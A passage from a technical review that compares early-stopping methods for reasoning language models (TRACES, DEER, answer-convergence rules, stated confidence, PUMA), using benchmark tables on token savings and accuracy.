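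Here C and E are the numbers of constructive and evaluative paragraphs so far, and R is 1 if there are no paragraphs of either kind. When R has been below a threshold δ for five consecutive paragraphs, the software stops the model and prompts it for its best current answer.

Here is an invented trace with δ at 0.7:

| Paragraph | Step type | C | E | R | Paragraphs in a row below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
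| 1 | problem restatement | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | definition recall | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | formula substitution | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | problem restatement | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | verification | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 | final conclusion | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | verification | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 8 | self-talk | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 9 | verification | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 10 | verification | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 5 |

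The software stops the trace after paragraph 10. Paragraph 8 belongs to the "other" class, so it leaves the ratio unchanged but still counts towards the five.

Calculation also falls into the "other" class, which is a weakness. Suppose a model restates the problem, recalls a definition and verifies an intermediate result twice, so that R is 0.50. If δ is 0.6 and the next four paragraphs are all calculation, R stays at 0.50 and the software stops the model mid-derivation. Such stops are more likely on hard problems. In correct traces on MATH training problems, the model wrote an average of 0.25 evaluative paragraphs before first reaching the answer at the easiest level and 4.4 at the hardest.

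The stated reason for a stop is also only as reliable as the labels. GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 paragraphs five times, and its agreement with itself was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its agreement with the larger GPT-4o was 0.60, and with two open models 0.46 and 0.39. Belkhiter and colleagues did not compare the labels with human judgements. They found that the method tolerates some errors, and that replacing the 13 types with two, early and late reasoning, made little difference to the results. The finer types therefore add detail for a human reader but contribute little to the stopping decision.

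### TRACES compared with DEER

Belkhiter and colleagues wrote their own implementation of DEER and ran it once with two models. They ran TRACES at six thresholds, from 0.4 to 0.9. The table compares DEER with the TRACES setting whose savings were closest:

| Model | Benchmark | DEER: tokens saved | DEER: accuracy | TRACES: tokens saved | TRACES: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 63% | 0.854 | 65% | 0.752 |
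| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 73% | 0.925 | 64% | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 48% | 0.424 | 47% | 0.469 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | MATH-500 | 41% | 0.834 | 36% | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | GSM8K | 26% | 0.805 | 29% | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | GPQA-Diamond | 32% | 0.414 | 29% | 0.444 |

In Belkhiter and colleagues' table, TRACES and DEER each win three of the six comparisons, although they write that the TRACES settings matching DEER's savings are more accurate. On MATH-500, DEER was more accurate with both models, by 10 points with Qwen3-8B. To match DEER's accuracy in that case, TRACES could save only 41% of the tokens instead of 63%. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, DEER saved more tokens than any TRACES setting and was more accurate than the setting with the closest savings.

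TRACES did beat DEER on GPQA-Diamond with both models. With Qwen3-8B, it led by 4.5 points, or about nine of the 198 questions, but both methods scored well below full reasoning, which reached 0.545. Testing DEER at several thresholds would have been fairer, because a stricter threshold might have kept more of that accuracy.

### Simpler rivals and harder problems

Belkhiter and colleagues also compared TRACES with fixed token budgets, set at multiples of the model's average trace length on each benchmark. The two approaches performed about equally. Where a budget did better at a similar token count, the margin was at most 2 to 4 points. Belkhiter and colleagues defend TRACES by arguing that a budget requires knowing the average length in advance.

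The right TRACES threshold also depends on the kind of question. With a distilled 14-billion-parameter model and a threshold (δ) of 0.6, TRACES saved 35% of the tokens on GPQA-Diamond and left accuracy at 60.3%. On AIME, the same threshold saved 39% and lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 30.0%. For very hard tasks, Belkhiter and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 and expect larger losses even then. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of contest-style problems, a threshold of 0.5 saved 34% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and cut its accuracy from 38% to 12%.

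Simply asking the model to be brief sometimes worked even better than TRACES. The team added an instruction to the user's message not to be verbose or verify too much. On MATH-500, TRACES and this instruction each saved Qwen3-8B about 41% of its tokens, but accuracy was 85.8% with TRACES and 89.0% with the instruction. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the instruction saved 39% and raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.8%, while TRACES saved 38% and lowered accuracy to 85.2%. TRACES beat most such prompts with two older distilled models. Unlike TRACES, though, a prompt doesn't require access to the raw trace, so customers of closed models can use one too.

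Classifying the text may be more useful for spotting traces that have gone wrong. Belkhiter and colleagues counted how often a model went from evaluative steps to constructive ones and back. QwQ-32B averaged 6.4 of these loops in correct traces and 15.9 in incorrect ones, and the two distilled models showed the same pattern. Incorrect traces tend to be longer, which probably explains part of the difference. Belkhiter and colleagues did not build a stopping rule on these loops.

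### Waiting for trial answers to agree

Another readable signal is the trial answer. If the model gives the same answer at several checkpoints in a row, it may have finished. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, by Liu and Wang, uses this signal, as does DynaSoR. Liu and Wang define the convergence ratio as the share of the trace that the model needs before its trial answer stops changing. The ratio is most often near 0 on a set of factual questions, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024. Where it is 0.8, even a rule that detected convergence instantly could save only about 20% of the steps. A real rule can detect only that an answer has not changed for a while, not that it is final.

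Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested whether any rule of this kind is both safe and economical. They stored traces from two models on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and probed them every 64 tokens or at events such as drops in entropy. They then tried 3,520 rules, which varied mainly in how many recent trial answers the software inspects (from 1 to 30) and what share of them must agree. Before looking at held-out data, they fixed three standards that combine a largest acceptable loss of accuracy with a smallest acceptable saving. They applied the same standards to a variant of DEER:

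| Standard | Largest loss allowed | Smallest saving allowed | Agreement rules that passed | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 point | 10% | none | lost 0.33 points, saved 28.2% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | none | lost 1.03 points, saved 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | none | lost 2.75 points, saved 31.9% |

Agreement rules that saved 10% of the tokens lost at least 2.7 points of accuracy, and those that saved 30% lost at least 11.8 points. The results hardly changed on held-out problems and on two other models. Leaving the probe tokens out of the count did not make any rule pass.

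The size of the failure depends partly on how the results are averaged. Each benchmark counts equally, although the set used for selection held only six AIME and eight AMC problems per run. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, the best safe rule fell just short of the 10% saving. All the questions were competition mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other subjects.

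Agreement between probes can mislead because a probe forces the model to give an answer even if it doesn't have one yet. On one MATH-500 problem, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model answered 37 in ten consecutive probes and later reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues probed the same points of each trace with two differently worded prompts. The prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% near the end, so early answers depend heavily on the wording of the probe. In a separate exploratory run, two annotators examined all 134 cases in which the probes had agreed on a wrong answer and judged that the model had settled on that answer in only a quarter of them.

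Requiring more consecutive answers to match makes the rule less likely to stop on an answer that the model would later have dropped, but it saves fewer tokens. When 12 answers had to match, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, and 10.6% of its stops (216) returned an answer of this kind. In 155 of these 216 cases, the early answer was wrong and the final answer would have been correct, and in 16 the reverse was true. When 24 answers had to match, the share of these stops fell to 7.0% and the saving to 13%.

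DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it measures and in where it probes, so Mo and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows the most that each combination saved while losing at most one point of accuracy:

| Signal | Probes on the regular schedule | Probes where DEER places them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of trial answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in a trial answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

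The probability of an answer therefore carries information about whether the reasoning is finished that the text of the answer lacks.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) also found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that agreement rules stop too soon. In their main comparison, across three models and five benchmarks, Answer Convergence saved 82–91% of the tokens and lost 23–59 points of accuracy. DynaSoR lost 2–12 points and saved 37% of the tokens with one model but almost none with the other two. When Mo and colleagues ran DynaSoR's released rule, it saved 77–90% and lost 56–70 points. The rule's behaviour evidently depends heavily on the model, the benchmark and implementation details.

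Sampling several answers at one checkpoint shows how divided the model is at that moment, while agreement across successive checkpoints only shows that one line of reasoning has kept its answer. But counting the distinct answers among K samples requires the model to write K answers at every checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues designed EAT to avoid that computation.

### Asking the model how sure it is

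Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) have the model state its confidence in words. Their paper shares its title, *Think Just Enough*, with Sharma and Chopra's study of token entropy. A system prompt defines ten labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Whenever the model writes "Wait", the software opens a confidence field and the model fills in a label. If the label is "Almost certain", the software inserts the end-of-thinking token. If the model tries to end the trace with a lower label, the software replaces its end-of-thinking token with "Wait".

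They compared this with DEER on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, averaging three runs:

| Model | Full reasoning: accuracy | DEER: accuracy | DEER: reasoning saved | Stated confidence: accuracy | Stated confidence: reasoning saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8% | 77.5% | 19% | 79.2% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 78.8% | 31% | 81.3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 66.8% | 68.2% | 18% | 67.4% | 24% |

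On these figures, stated confidence works about as well as DEER and doesn't need token probabilities. But the averages give AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500, and most of QwQ-32B's gain over full reasoning comes from three more correct answers on AIME 2024. The system prompt also tells the model to look for errors and reason thoroughly before claiming high confidence, which may have changed the reasoning itself, apart from any early stopping.

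The labels are a coarse measure. They cluster near the top of the scale, and lowering the threshold from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" changed almost nothing. On AIME 2024, the correlation between the stated labels and a measure based on token probabilities was only 0.33, so neither can replace the other. Stopping by stated confidence also shortened the output of an instruction-tuned model with no separate reasoning phase, but it reduced accuracy much more.

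### Detecting repetition

PUMA, the method that Min and colleagues propose, looks for steps that add nothing new. It uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The team trained a small one, with 0.6 billion parameters, to separate steps that advance a solution from steps that restate or re-derive earlier ones. General similarity isn't enough for this, because two steps on the same topic can both make progress. The method then works as follows:

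1. The software compares each new step with the one before it. If the similarity is above 0.35, it flags the step as redundant.
2. At a flagged step, the model writes a trial answer, and the software computes its confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
3. At the next flagged step, the model writes another trial answer.
4. The software forces the exit if the first confidence was above 0.98, the two answers match, and the confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03. Otherwise, the model reasons on.

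After 50 steps, a fallback ends the trace if it contains a long enough run of redundant steps and any trial answer so far has had a confidence of at least 0.8. For the three models that Min and colleagues examined, full reasoning would also have given a wrong answer in 53–68% of these exits, so the fallback mostly saves tokens on questions the model can't solve.

Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average, counting the tokens its probes used, and roughly preserved accuracy. With two distilled models, it answered 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as full reasoning, while DEER was slower than full reasoning with both. However, in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, PUMA lost 15 points on mathematics and science with Qwen3.5-4B, more than DEER did.

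Min and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, whose full reasoning scored 58.0%:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the redundancy check | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the requirement that answers match | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55.3% |

Removing the confidence threshold hurt PUMA the most, so the method depends on the kind of probability that Belkhiter and colleagues want to avoid. But the redundancy check also improved accuracy, and without it the software ran 3.3 times as many probes. In PUMA, the text is most useful for choosing when to probe, and the probabilities are most useful for deciding whether to stop.

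The same study also casts some doubt on the advantage of TRACES over DEER on GPQA-Diamond. When Min and colleagues re-ran DEER on that benchmark, it lost no accuracy with any of the three models in the main comparison, but its probes made it use 8–313% more tokens than full reasoning. In the re-run by Belkhiter and colleagues, DEER saved tokens but lost accuracy. The two re-runs used different models, but the opposite results suggest that the implementation matters too.

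PUMA also left more coherent traces than full reasoning or DEER. A judge model, GPT-5.4, used a scale from 10 to 100 to score the reasoning each method kept. PUMA's traces averaged 57.5 for coherence, compared with 41.5 for full reasoning and 37.9 for DEER. Full reasoning scored slightly higher for completeness, at 67.6, compared with 64.8 for PUMA and 62.4 for DEER.

### The forced exit remains

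All the methods in this section still need a way to end the trace and draw out an answer. They differ in what they need before that point:

| Method | What the software examines | Probes during the reasoning | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES | the type of each paragraph | none | no |
| Answer Convergence, DynaSoR | whether trial answers agree | a trial answer at each checkpoint | no |
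| Distinct answers in K samples | how many answers differ | K trial answers at each checkpoint | no |
| Stated confidence | a label written by the model | a short label at each "Wait" | no |
| PUMA | repetition, then trial answers | a trial answer at flagged steps | yes |

An agreement rule could return the agreed trial answer instead of asking for a new one, but its probes have already interrupted the reasoning to get that answer.

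Training can remove the need for a forced exit. Min and colleagues used PUMA's exit points to train the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct and short traces. Without any stopping software, the trained model averaged 67.0% on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, compared with 63.0% for the original model, and used 34.9% fewer tokens. Training with exit points at fixed intervals gave an average of 63.2% and a similar reduction in tokens. Training requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards the model ends its own traces.
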